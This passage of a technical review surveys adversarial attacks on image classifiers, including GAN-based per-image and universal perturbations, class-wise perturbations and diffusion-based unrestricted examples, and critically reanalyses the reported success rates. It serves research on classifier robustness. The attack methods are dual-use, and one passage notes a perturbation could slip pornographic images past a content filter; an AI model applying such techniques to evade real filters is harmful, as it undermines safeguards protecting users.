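| AdvGAN | Secret | Black-box | 92.76% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | Secret | White-box | 92.52% |
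| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | Secret | White-box | 89.62% |
| Guided Local Attack (2021) | Secret | White-box | 88.00% |

An accuracy of 92.76% means 724 wrong answers out of 10,000, including any mistakes the network would have made without an attack. Assuming that neither attack corrected such mistakes, there were at most 221 of them, because the weakest black-box entry left accuracy at 97.79%. AdvGAN's fooling rate on correctly classified digits was therefore between about 5% and 7%.

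Such a low fooling rate could win because the network was hard to fool. It had trained on attacks of exactly the permitted size, and MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels make L-infinity changes of 0.3 unusually easy to resist. The network's accuracy against the black-box entries ranged from 92.76% to 97.79%. AdvGAN beat the runner-up by 0.78 points, or 78 digits.

Later white-box attacks on the same secret network did only slightly better. The best one on the *mnist challenge* page, from August 2021, reduces accuracy to 88.00%, or 1,200 wrong answers. AdvGAN had already caused 60% as many errors without access to the weights. Square Attack, which needs only the network's outputs, reduced accuracy to 88.25% in 2020. PGD with 50 restarts had reached 89.62% in November 2017, so nearly four years of new attacks lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. The network's accuracy under the strongest possible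 attack is probably not far below 88%, although these results can't prove it.

The comparison on the public network overstates AdvGAN's advantage over PGD. AdvGAN won there by almost five points, but on the secret network, 50 restarts improved PGD by 2.9 points over a single run. If Xiao and colleagues ran PGD only once per image, as the 93.66% suggests, 50 restarts would have closed more than half the gap. AdvGAN's result is still strong for a network that computes each perturbation in one pass. However, Xiao and colleagues first trained the generator on the same classifier, and the term "semi-white-box" doesn't cover this training.

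### AI-GAN

AdvGAN needs a new generator for each target class. AI-GAN, by Bai and colleagues, gives its generator the target label as a second input, as GAP++ does. One generator can therefore target any of the ten classes.

AI-GAN also changes the discriminator, which learns to give attacked images their correct class as well as separate them from real ones. Its training images include attacked copies from both the generator and a separate attacker, so it becomes an adversarially trained classifier. The generator has to make both this classifier and the target network output the chosen label. Bai and colleagues say the robust discriminator strengthens the generator and steadies the training. Their losses contain no distance term, but they limit the L-infinity norm of the perturbations to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

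| Classifier | AI-GAN, average | AI-GAN, range over targets | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 99.1% | 97.0–100.0% | 97.9% |
| MNIST, model C | 98.5% | 96.3–99.5% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 95.4% | 94.3–95.9% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 95.8% | 88.9–98.9% | 99.3% |

The AdvGAN column uses figures from Xiao and colleagues. Bai and colleagues swap the two CIFAR-10 figures, apparently by mistake, giving 99.3% for ResNet-32 and 94.7% for Wide ResNet-34. In either order, AI-GAN leads in three of the four cases, but its average is 0.3 points below AdvGAN's. Its practical advantage is that it needs only one generator where AdvGAN needs ten. AI-GAN also averages 87.8% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred possible targets.

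Bai and colleagues repeated the test on defended classifiers, again with images made against the undefended versions. AI-GAN had the highest rate in 7 of 12 cases, which hardly supports their claim that it "nearly outperforms all other approaches". Many of the rates are close to 10%, which is about what an attack with no effect would score if the count included images that already belonged to the target class. But Carlini-Wagner scores 0.00% and 0.02% in two of the same rows, so the attacks may not all have been counted the same way. Their CIFAR-10 rates for AdvGAN also differ from those in the original AdvGAN paper. For ResNet-32 under iterative training, they report 9.3%, while the original paper reports 29.5%.

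### Why GAP++ scored 12% and AI-GAN over 96%

On MNIST, AI-GAN reached at least 96% targeted success for every target class, while Mao and colleagues report an average of 12.5% for GAP++. Both attacks use one generator that takes the target label as input, and neither was tested against a defended network.

AI-GAN's larger budget, 0.3 against 0.2 for GAP++, must account for some of the gap. It would account for more if Mao and colleagues measured 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is equivalent to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But raising the GAP++ budget from 0.15 to 0.2 increased its untargeted fooling rate by only 8 to 15 points. Another 0.1 would have to produce a far larger increase to raise targeted success from 12.5% to 96%.

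Different ways of counting cannot explain the gap between AI-GAN and GAP++. If AI-GAN's rate includes digits that already belonged to the target class, about a tenth of the total, removing them would lower its average on model A only from 99.1% to 99.0%. The same correction could remove nearly all of GAP++'s 12.5%, so counting both the same way might widen the gap.

The experiments also used different classifiers, and Mao and colleagues enlarged the digits. But AdvGAN had similar success on three MNIST classifiers of different designs, and no ordinary MNIST network in any of these experiments withstood a good attack at a perturbation size of 0.2.

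The most likely remaining explanation for GAP++'s weak targeted results is that its generator trained badly on MNIST. The lack of a discriminator is a less likely cause, because AdvGAN still reached 91.1% without one and GAP's targeted attacks on ImageNet also worked well without one. The GAP++ generator had half an hour to learn both the untargeted attack and the targeted ones, and it may have learned perturbations that cause errors without pushing the classifier toward the target class. That would explain why GAP++ caused many errors but few in the target class.

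### Generators that take several steps

In more recent designs, the generator changes the image in repeated steps, similar to those of BIM. In NODE-AdvGAN, a small network with six convolutional layers takes the current image and outputs a direction of change. The attack moves the image a short way in that direction, then applies the same network to the result, for five steps in all. These steps numerically solve a neural ordinary differential equation, which is a differential equation whose right-hand side is a neural network. Training the network requires the classifier's gradient, but running the attack doesn't.

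Xie and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 15/255, almost twice the usual one. The last column gives approximate L2 norms, calculated from their PSNR values for VGG16.

| Attack | VGG16 | ResNet34 | DenseNet121 | L2 norm, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.3% | 56.0% | 39.9% | 3.2 |
| BIM, ten steps | 90.5% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 1.5 |
| BIM with Nesterov momentum | 90.3% | 97.5% | 72.7% | 2.6 |
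| AdvGAN | 97.1% | 86.9% | 74.7% | 2.9 |
| NODE-AdvGAN | 97.5% | 89.4% | 87.1% | 2.4 |

NODE-AdvGAN has a higher success rate than AdvGAN on all three networks. On VGG16 it also uses smaller perturbations, which is better evidence of progress than a higher success rate alone. BIM's perturbations are much smaller still. AdvGAN's success rate on VGG16 was 6.5 points higher than BIM's, but its perturbations had nearly twice the L2 norm. On ResNet34, AdvGAN's success rate was lower than BIM's.

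The BIM results also look weak. Elsewhere, ten-step BIM fooled a similar CIFAR-10 network on almost every image at 3/255. Here, BIM failed on 8–31% of the images with a budget five times as large. We therefore can't tell from the table whether a generator can match a well-run iterative attack at the same budget.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures in MNIST's format, NODE-AdvGAN succeeded 97.9–99.1% of the time at 15/255, compared with 97.1–98.7% for AdvGAN. The gains were larger when images made against one network were used to attack another. When Xie and colleagues attacked ResNet34 with CIFAR-10 images made against VGG16, training at 10/255 and testing at 15/255 raised success from 46% to 71%. They found that the same change also helped the original AdvGAN.

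Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAR-AdvGAN*, applied this approach to larger photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. Their generator also works in steps, receiving both the current image and the original at each one. The loss penalises the L2 norm of each step and the total L2 distance from the original. They added these penalties because AdvGAN's perturbations grew rapidly when they applied its generator repeatedly, much as Baluja and Fischer's digits degraded in a chain.

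The attacks are compared at "perturbation rates" of about 8, 9 and 10, which are the measured sizes of the finished perturbations rather than limits set in advance. The next table gives average success on seven other networks for images made against Inception-v3, with the measured perturbation rate in brackets.

| Attack | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 18.9% (8.79) | 20.3% (9.74) | 21.6% (10.69) |
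| AdvGAN | 31.0% (8.41) | 58.0% (9.88) | 63.8% (10.26) |
| PAR-AdvGAN | 55.6% (8.29) | 66.5% (9.27) | 72.8% (9.95) |

PAR-AdvGAN does better than AdvGAN here with slightly smaller perturbations. AdvGAN's success nearly doubles as perturbation size rises from 8.41 to 9.88, so even a modest mismatch in size could determine which method does better. But with images made against another network, Inception-ResNet-v2, AdvGAN had the higher average at the largest size, 73.7% to 57.2%.

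The rates appear to be average changes per pixel value in grey levels. FGSM changes every value by the full budget, except where a pixel is already close to black or white, so its three rates would fit budgets of 9/255, 10/255 and 11/255. In a separate test, PAR-AdvGAN had rates of 9.0 to 11.4 with an L-infinity limit of 16. If both readings are right, attacks with the same rate had different budgets, and PAR-AdvGAN could change single values by about 50% more than FGSM. The comparison would then be fair for average change but not for L-infinity.

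PAR-AdvGAN processed 335 images a second against Inception-v3, compared with 177 for FGSM and 5.5 for PGD. It was less than twice as fast as FGSM, whereas Xie and colleagues found the single-pass AdvGAN more than 20 times as fast as FGSM on CIFAR-10.

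## One perturbation for every image

AdvGAN, GAP and the other generators so far fit a new perturbation to each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds unchanged to every image, so the attacker never has to see the image in advance. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) mentions a semi-transparent sticker on a camera, which changes every picture in the same way. A universal perturbation needs a larger norm than a per-image attack to cause a similar share of errors, and on CIFAR-10 the norm seems to be several times larger.

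### Finding a universal perturbation and counting its successes

*Universal adversarial perturbations* defines a universal perturbation v by two conditions:

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ and P(C(x + v) ≠ C(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ξ is the budget and 1 − δ is the minimum fooling rate, the share of randomly drawn images whose labels v must change.

The paper's algorithm builds v out of DeepFool perturbations. It starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If v already changes an image's label, the algorithm skips that image. Otherwise, DeepFool finds the smallest extra perturbation that moves the image across the decision boundary. The algorithm adds this to v and projects the sum back into the budget. It repeats this process until v fools enough of the training images. With 10,000 ImageNet photographs and an L-infinity budget of 10/255, the resulting perturbations fooled six networks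 on 78–94% of 50,000 other photographs.

Universal perturbations tend to push images toward a few dominant labels, which can limit the fooling rate when a dataset has only ten classes. If a perturbation makes an accurate classifier label every CIFAR-10 image "frog", the classifier still labels the frogs correctly, so the fooling rate is about 90% and accuracy falls to 10%. A per-image attack can raise the fooling rate to 100% and reduce accuracy to 0%. Results in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) fit this pattern. One version of PGD reduced an ordinary supervised network to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while nine universal attacks left it with 9.8–14.5%.

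### Why the norm has to be larger

As Mummadi and colleagues prove, a universal attack, like a generator, cannot do more damage than the best per-image attack with the same budget.

How much the fooling rate drops with a shared perturbation depends on how similar the attack directions are across images. With a linear classifier and two classes, the attack directions for the two classes are opposite. Adding v shifts every image's score by the same amount, w·v, so a shift that moves one class across the boundary moves the other further away from it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that one perturbation can therefore fool only half of a balanced dataset, however large the perturbation is.

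With more classes, a perturbation can combine several directions, but each added direction increases its norm. Suppose m images each lie at an L2 distance of 1 from the boundary, in directions at right angles to one another. A perturbation of norm 1 is enough to fool any one of them. To fool them all, a single perturbation v must have a component of 1 in each direction, so its norm is √m, which is 3 for nine directions and 10 for a hundred.

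Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove a more general result for boundaries that are flat near each image. If the shortest paths from the images to the boundary lie close to a space of m dimensions, a single perturbation with a norm on the order of √m fools most images. The theorem counts an image as fooled if either adding or subtracting the perturbation changes its label. Random noise needs a norm on the order of √n, where n is the number of values in the image. On CIFAR-10, √n is about 55. For a linear classifier with ten classes, m is at most 9, so √m is at most 3.

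For deep networks, m is larger than the number of classes, and the flat model predicts larger norms than attackers need. The researchers attribute the difference to curvature. In a few directions, the boundary bends toward most images, so a perturbation along one of these directions crosses it at a smaller norm. To test this on a CIFAR-10 network, they estimated these directions from 100 images and drew random perturbations from the space they span. These perturbations fooled nearly 85% of new images at a fifth of the norm that random noise needs to fool most images. The DeepFool-based algorithm did about as well, but needed at least 2,000 training images.

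*Universal adversarial perturbations* reports that, on ImageNet, a universal perturbation with an L2 norm of 7.8 fooled one network on 85% of the images. Random noise would need a norm of about 78 to do the same. Dividing 78 by √n, which is about 388 for these photographs, gives a typical per-image distance of 0.2. By this rough comparison, the universal perturbation was nearly 40 times as long as a per-image one and a tenth as long as random noise.

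The gap between universal and per-image perturbations looks smaller on CIFAR-10. Mummadi and colleagues attacked a network with 93.25% accuracy using a universal version of PGD, which averages the loss over a random batch of images at each step. The smallest L-infinity budget they found at which one perturbation caused 75% errors was 14.9/255, or 0.058. FAB, which fits a perturbation to each image, caused 79% errors at 2/255 on Croce and Hein's ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Differences between the networks are unlikely to account for most of this sevenfold gap.

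A per-image perturbation can weaken what is already in the image, for example by blurring an object's edges. A universal perturbation can't do this, because the edges are in a different place in every image. It can only add a pattern that suggests another class, and the pattern has to be strong enough to outweigh the real object.

### Universal Adversarial Networks

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, trained a generator to produce universal perturbations. Their Universal Adversarial Network, or UAN, never receives an image as input. Training works as follows:

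1. The attacker draws 100 random numbers from a normal distribution, and the generator turns them into a perturbation δ the size of an image.
2. The attacker multiplies δ by a factor ω to get δ′. The norm of δ′ starts at about a tenth of the budget, and the attacker raises it whenever the loss stops falling.
3. The attacker adds δ′ to training images and updates the generator through the fixed classifier, as in GAP.

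For an image that the classifier originally labelled c, the untargeted loss is

max(log p(c) − log p(strongest other class), −κ) + α‖δ′‖ₚ,

where p gives the class probabilities for the attacked image. If c still has 70% and the strongest other class has 20%, the first term is log 3.5, or 1.25. Hayes and Danezis adapted this term from the Carlini-Wagner loss and set κ to 0, so it also stops at zero.

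Stopping at zero is especially useful for a universal perturbation, because all the images share the same limited change. Mummadi and colleagues explain that cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an attacker who maximises it may get extremely confident errors on some images while others are still classified correctly. They avoid this by capping the loss.

The second term of the UAN loss, with α set to 4, penalises distance. It may have had little effect, because if the attacker recalculates ω for every output, the norm of δ′ follows the schedule in step 2 regardless of what the generator produces.

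Hayes and Danezis limited the perturbation's norm to 4% of the image's norm. In L-infinity this is about 10/255, or 0.039, slightly above the usual CIFAR-10 budget. They give the L2 equivalent as 2,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 7.8 on the 0-to-1 scale, but that figure suits only ImageNet photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of roughly 30, so 4% would be about 1.2.

The table gives error rates on the CIFAR-10 test images. Without an attack, the three classifiers misclassified 8.8%, 6.3% and 5.0% of them. Fast Feature Fool is an earlier universal attack that uses no training images.

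| Norm | Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-101 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | UAN | 66.6% | 85.1% | 75.0% |
| L-infinity | DeepFool-based algorithm | 57.2% | 76.0% | 67.9% |
| L-infinity | Fast Feature Fool | 20.1% | 36.5% | 34.1% |
| L2 | UAN | 69.5% | 84.2% | 75.9% |
| L2 | DeepFool-based algorithm | 67.0% | 84.9% | 76.7% |

The UAN's L-infinity success rates are about 63%, 84% and 74% on the images that each classifier originally got right, assuming that the attack corrected none of the classifier's earlier mistakes. In L-infinity, the UAN outperforms both other attacks and leads the DeepFool-based algorithm by 7 to 9 points. In L2, the DeepFool-based algorithm is slightly ahead on two of the three networks, although Hayes and Danezis say that their attack consistently outperforms both others.

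AdvGAN, which fits its perturbation to each image, had targeted success rates of 95% and 99% on two CIFAR-10 networks at the smaller budget of 8/255. The UAN did worse with a larger budget and an easier task, as expected of a universal attack. GAP++ did worse than the UAN even though it produced a separate perturbation for each image, causing error rates of only 56–66% on three CIFAR-10 classifiers at a budget of 0.05. A generator that receives the image can still output the same perturbation every time, so a well-trained one should do at least as well as a universal attack. Unless Mao and colleagues measured their budgets on a different pixel scale, these low error rates are further evidence that GAP++ was badly trained.

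The UAN results for targeted attacks include a plot of success against perturbation size for each CIFAR-10 class, with L-infinity norms up to about 10% of the image's. The curves are S-shaped: success rises slowly while the perturbation fools only images that the classifier barely got right, then climbs steeply, and levels off when only the most confidently classified images remain. ResNet-101 was the easiest network to fool for nearly every target class, and VGG-19 the hardest. The untargeted attack has only one point per norm, so its curve is unknown.

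Hayes and Danezis also trained the generator on fewer images. On ResNet-101, 10,000 training images gave a success rate of 80.2%, close to the rate with all 50,000, but 50 images gave only 17.1%, which is 11 points above the classifier's ordinary error rate. Their claim that the number of images has no significant effect holds from about 10,000 images upward, but not at 50.

### One perturbation for each class

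An attacker who knows an image's true class can use a different perturbation for each class. This solves the problem with the two-class linear classifier, because the attacker can then move images from both classes toward the boundary. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) calculates such perturbations directly from a network's weights, without training data or repeated optimisation. The method starts from a per-image attack and makes two approximations.

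| Attack | MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-image baseline | 97.47% | 97.45% |
| Aimed at the average of the other classes | 81.45% | 83.89% |
| Also using a linear copy of the network | 87.49% | 51.75% |

These fooling rates are the percentage of images whose predicted label changed. The networks had 99.3% accuracy on MNIST and 83.6% on CIFAR-10. Random perturbations changed the label of 8–10% of images.

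The baseline picks the class with the nearest boundary, as DeepFool does, and moves every value by ε in the direction that helps that class most. The nearest class varies from image to image, so a class-wise perturbation cannot depend on it.

The first approximation therefore replaces the nearest class's weights with the average weights of all the other classes. This weakens the attack because the average direction may barely raise the nearest class's score. Take an image with three pixels and two rival classes, whose scores trail the true class's by 0.3 and 3. Suppose the closer rival's weights differ from the true class's by (1, 1, 1), and the other's by (−3, 1, 1). Raising all three pixels by 0.1 brings the closer rival level. The average difference is (−1, 1, 1), so the approximation lowers the first pixel, which cancels the effect of raising one of the other two. The attacker must then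 change each pixel by 0.3, three times as much.

The perturbation still depends on the image at this point because the network's gradient does. A neuron with a ReLU activation outputs zero when its input is negative, so different images activate different neurons. Gupta and colleagues remove the activations and replace max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, with averaging. The resulting network has the same weights but is linear, so its gradient is the same for every image. On CIFAR-10, this lowers the fooling rate by another 32 points, presumably because the discarded activations carry much of the information about which changes matter for a given photograph.

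On MNIST the linear copy raised the fooling rate by six points. One possible reason is that a budget of 0.3 is a long single step, and the gradient at the original digit may be unreliable that far away. Digits of the same class also look much alike, so one perturbation can work across them more easily than across photographs.

The CIFAR-10 result is weak for its perturbation size. Gupta and colleagues reached a fooling rate of about 50% at 16/255 using each image's true class, whereas the UAN reached error rates of 67–85% at 10/255 without using it. Their method's advantage is speed, since it computes perturbations for a new network in seconds. They suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the class could add one class's perturbation to every image to stop the classifier from ever giving that label, for example to get pornographic images past a filter.

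### Many perturbations from one generator

A generator with random input can produce many different universal perturbations. Hayes and Danezis found that its error rates on CIFAR-10 stayed within about a point of those for a generator trained with a single fixed input. *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) added a loss term that favours perturbations with different effects on the classifier's output. On ImageNet, with a limit of 10/255, the average fooling rate over 100 of these perturbations was higher than that of the DeepFool-based algorithm on five of six networks. Poursaeed and colleagues also beat that algorithm on ImageNet at the same limit, with fooling rates of 80–84% on three networks, compared with 78–79%.

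GAP's universal perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 83.7% of the images, while its separate perturbations for each image fooled the network on 80.8% at the same budget. The per-image generator could in principle have produced the same universal perturbation for every image, so its training must have stopped well short of the best result.

Newer attacks have raised these rates further. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) reports a fooling rate of 96.3% on VGG-16 at 10/255 without using any training images. On CIFAR-10, *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) presents universal perturbations meant to make a classifier predict a chosen label, at 16/255 and 32/255, which are two and four times the usual 8/255.

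### Universal attacks on defended classifiers

Training a classifier on a fixed collection of universal perturbations gives little protection against new ones. For 20 rounds, Hayes and Danezis trained a generator against a CIFAR-10 network, then retrained the network on the generator's output. Each time, the retrained network resisted the old generator almost completely, but a new generator could fool it again. By the last round, the attack's success had fallen by only 25%.

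Mummadi and colleagues got better results by recalculating the perturbations at every training step. They split each batch into groups of up to 64 images and computed one perturbation per group. The budget needed to cause a 75% error rate rose from 14.9/255 to 22.7/255 with no loss of ordinary accuracy, and to 44.1/255 (0.173) when they let accuracy fall from 93% to 90%. Standard adversarial training, which computes a separate perturbation for each image, came within about 5/255 of this at the same accuracy.

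An MNIST experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests why adversarial training on per-image perturbations also helps against universal attacks. They collected per-image perturbations for many digits and found the five directions they had most in common. Random combinations of those directions fooled an ordinary network on 36% of digits on average, but an adversarially trained network on only 1.7%.

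## Generated images with no norm limit

Every attack described so far changes an existing image, so one can calculate the norm of the change. A generator can also draw a new image, for example a three that the classifier classifies as an eight. This image has no original, so it has no perturbation norm. It also may not really show a three, so people have to check the label.

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song et al., 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic-looking image that the classifier labels differently from people. The paper's example is a stop sign that an attacker makes from scratch, perhaps in a different font or size. The definition covers norm-limited adversarial examples, but it also covers a classifier's ordinary mistakes. One MNIST network in the paper mislabels 1.6% of the test digits without any attack,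 and each of those digits that people can read meets the definition. Since almost every classifier has unrestricted adversarial examples, the useful question is how easily an attacker can produce them.

### Searching a generator for mistakes

Song and colleagues first trained a generator g(z, y), which turns a list of random numbers z and a class y into an image of that class. They trained it with a discriminator and with an auxiliary classifier c, which learns to recognise the classes. The classifier under attack, f, played no part in this training. To make f read a y as a t, the attacker draws a random starting point z⁰ and then adjusts z to minimise

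−log f(t | g(z, y)) + λ₁ · average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ log c(y | g(z, y)).

The first term falls as f gives the target class a higher probability. The second penalises any random number that moves more than ε from its starting value, so that searches from different starting points don't all end at the same image. This ε limits the generator's input, not the pixels. The third term keeps the auxiliary classifier's prediction at y. This prediction stands in for human judgement, but the classifier may still predict y when people would see another digit.

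Song and colleagues therefore had five online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk label each image. The workers could also answer that it belonged to no class, and the majority vote decided the label. On real MNIST digits, the vote matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

The attacks targeted three MNIST networks. Two had certified defences, meaning that a proof limits the errors any perturbation of up to 0.1 can cause. Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained the third with perturbations of up to 0.3.

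| Network | Norm-limited attacks | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Certified network A | at most 35.0%, at 0.1 | 86.6% |
| Certified network B | at most 5.8%, at 0.1 | 88.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 10.4%, at 0.3 | 85.2% |

The norm-limited figures are the share of a fixed set of digits that the network gets wrong. In the last column, the network mislabels every image by design, and the rate is the share that people assign to the intended class. A rate of 88.8% therefore means that about one image in nine was not a legitimate example. It does not measure how many searches it took to find the others. This may be why the last column barely varies between networks. The rate varies more between digits. On the certified networks, it was above 80% for every class except ones, where it was 48% and 57%, perhaps because a single stroke can't change much before it stops looking like a one. Song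 and colleagues warn that their result on the adversarially trained network is not directly comparable with the 10.4%, which comes from an untargeted attack with small perturbations.

Their transfer test is better evidence that the images are valid. They took the images that fooled the adversarially trained network and that people had confirmed, and tested them on a network with the same architecture but ordinary training. It labelled 95.1% correctly, so most of the images were easy to classify and the search had found errors specific to the attacked network.

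Song and colleagues also compared their images with PGD's at a similar success rate. PGD needed a perturbation limit of 0.31 to reach 86.0% on network A and 0.2 to reach 83.5% on network B. People then saw an adversarial image beside a real digit and had to pick out the adversarial one. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Network | PGD images identified | Generated images identified |
|---|---|---|
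| Certified network A | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Certified network B | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The generated digits looked more natural than PGD's, but people still spotted more than three quarters of them. This comparison comes closest to putting the two kinds of attack on a common scale, because it pairs a success rate with the PGD budget needed to match it.

A generator that never trains against the classifier may be easy to defend against. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that standard adversarial training quickly stops the attack by Song and colleagues, because the classifier learns to label the images that the fixed generator can produce. The paper's own attack, which trains its generator against the classifier, had a success rate of 80%, and adversarial training failed to stop it.

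Song and colleagues left out CIFAR-10 because its classes are harder for paid workers to label reliably.

### Adaptive GAN and the MNIST Challenge

*Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (Tsai, 2018) describes Adaptive GAN, an attack that trains its generator against the classifier from the start. The generator receives random numbers, the class to draw and the target label that the classifier should output. Its loss combines the discriminator's output with the classifier's loss for the target label.

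The classifier's loss counts only images that have not yet fooled the classifier. Without this mask, the generator kept raising the classifier's confidence in the target after the label had changed, and its ones and sevens gained extra marks at the top and bottom that made them look like twos. AdvGAN's classifier loss has a similar effect because it stops at zero.

Against the MNIST Challenge network, Adaptive GAN had a success rate of 64.20%, compared with 10.38% for PGD with 50 restarts, the best contest attack that Tsai lists. But Adaptive GAN does not start from an original image, so the contest's perturbation limit of 0.3 cannot apply to it. Tsai acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat unfair. Because the attacks had different tasks, their success rates cannot be ranked together.

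Contest entrants must alter all 10,000 test digits, including those that are hardest to turn into errors, while a generator can produce mostly digits that the network tends to mislabel. In an extreme case, the network might mislabel 1.6% of ordinary digits. An attacker could then collect a million ordinary digits, keep the 16,000 that the network mislabels, and report a fooling rate of 100% without altering any. Tsai did not filter images this way, but training against the network also moves the generator's output toward digits that the network mislabels.

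The limit of 0.3 also gives some imperfect assurance that an image keeps its original label. For Adaptive GAN, the evidence for the labels is a grid of 100 sampled images that readers can judge. If people rejected 30% of the images that fooled the network, the success rate would fall from 64% to 45%. The attack would still be strong, but readers can't tell from the published rate whether the true figure is 64%, 45% or lower.

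Song and colleagues report a rate of 85.2% for their own adversarially trained target, but this is the share of fooling images that people accept, whereas Tsai appears to report the share of all generated images that fool the network. The 85.2% therefore does not show that their attack is stronger than Adaptive GAN either.

On CIFAR-10, Tsai retrained an existing generator and reached a 61.90% success rate against another adversarially trained network, compared with 52.94% for 20-step PGD. Tsai concedes that some of the images are unconvincing. In one retraining run, the network's accuracy on the generated images fell by 12% in two passes over the data. If that run produced the 61.90%, the network already misclassified roughly half of the generator's images before the retraining, and much of the success rate would come from poorly drawn images.

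### AdvFoolGen, a visible change to a real image

*AdvFoolGen* (Ding, Thakur and Li, 2020) tests an attack on CIFAR-10 that lies between slightly perturbing an image and generating a new one. An encoder compresses a photograph, together with a layer of faint noise, into a short random code, and a decoder builds a complete image from that code. The training loss penalises the L2 distance from the photograph but sets no limit on it. The loss also rewards images that the classifier places near its two least likely classes. The generated images keep the colours and object patterns of the originals, but the changes are obvious.

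The classifier was a VGG-19 network with 92.42% accuracy. The fooling ratio is the share of all test images for which its answer changed.

| Attack | Fooling ratio | L-infinity budget |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.82% | 0.07 |
| Iterative FGSM | 99% | 0.07 |
| DeepFool | 99% | not given |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | not given |
| GAP | 82% | not given |
| AdvFoolGen | 68.5–78.36% | not given |

AdvFoolGen's ratio is given as a range because it varied with the stage of training. It was the lowest in the table despite the visible changes. The FGSM budget of 0.07 is about 18/255, more than twice the usual limit. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are minimum-norm attacks, so only their distances would be informative. GAP's 82% is also hard to interpret. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, GAP needed a budget between 0.1 and 0.15 to fool that share of CIFAR-10 images, but Ding and colleagues may have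 used a different budget.

The AdvFoolGen paper argues that the attack's strength shows only once the classifier has a defence. After adversarial training, AdvFoolGen's fooling ratio was 60–65%, while the best of the other attacks, Carlini-Wagner, reached 41%. But the two were counted differently. For AdvFoolGen, the defended network had an eleventh class for attacked images, and an image counted as fooling the network if it was assigned to any other class. An altered image of a frog therefore counted as a success for the attacker even if the network still classified it as a frog. This rule may explain some or all of AdvFoolGen's lead.

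Ding and colleagues also say that human labelling is not feasible because people would label the images inconsistently. This undermines even the ratios measured without a defence, because when people can't agree on what an image shows, the classifier's changed answer may be as correct as its original one.

### Image distances in place of a norm

Recent unrestricted attacks mostly use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until an image appears. Between steps, the attacker changes the image to make the classifier more likely to choose a wrong label. *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) stops making these changes when the image fools the classifier and resumes them if later steps undo the effect.

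VENOM can generate an image from only noise and a text prompt. Running the same model on the same noise without the attack gives a clean image for comparison. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues report several measures of the difference, including SSIM, which is 1 for identical images. LPIPS is a learned distance that compares the two images' activations inside a trained network, with 0 meaning no difference. FID compares the statistics of such activations between two sets of images, and a lower score means the sets are more alike.

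They made 2,330 images for 466 ImageNet classes with each of four attacks on an undefended ResNet-50.

| Attack | Success | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VENOM | 99.18% | 0.877 | 0.058 | 14.5 |
| AdvDiff | 98.80% | 0.854 | 0.076 | 34.3 |
| AdvDiffuser | 31.38% | 0.787 | 0.161 | 21.3 |
| SD-NAE | 55.15% | 0.250 | 0.560 | 27.8 |

VENOM does best on every measure here, but the ranking of the other methods depends on the measure. AdvDiff is second by LPIPS and last by FID. None of these measures shows whether an image still depicts its intended class. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues found that SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser produced invalid images in nearly half of cases, and concluded that a fair comparison would require people to remove the corrupted images.

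A ResNet-50 labelled only 72% of their clean images correctly, even after the researchers had dropped ambiguous class names. An untargeted attack on these images would therefore start with an error rate of 28%.

*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) uses a similar push during the diffusion steps and can copy the most important regions of a reference photograph into the new image. Huang and Tang reject L-p norms as a poor match for human perception, but their main table compares ScoreAdv with PGD by success rate alone. On ResNet-50, ScoreAdv succeeds 97.6% of the time and PGD 94.4%. When the same images attack nine other networks, the averages are 51.2% for ScoreAdv and 23.8% for PGD. Readers can't tell from these rates how much of ScoreAdv's advantage comes from larger changes to the image.

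### Asking people whether an image looks modified

Papers on unrestricted attacks often claim that people can't notice the changes. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *SCOOTER* for six attacks on ImageNet photographs. Three of the attacks change colours (SemAdv, cAdv and NCF) and three use diffusion models (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA). The study covered only altered photographs, not images generated from scratch, and did not include VENOM or ScoreAdv.

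The 346 participants had passed tests for colour blindness, comprehension and attention. Each rated 50 randomly selected real photographs and 50 randomly selected successful adversarial images from one attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They did not know which images were real.

When an ordinary significance test finds no difference between real and attacked images, the images may be alike or the study may have been too small. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings of real and attacked images differ by less than 0.2. They based this threshold on how much the average rating of real photographs varied in simulated smaller samples.

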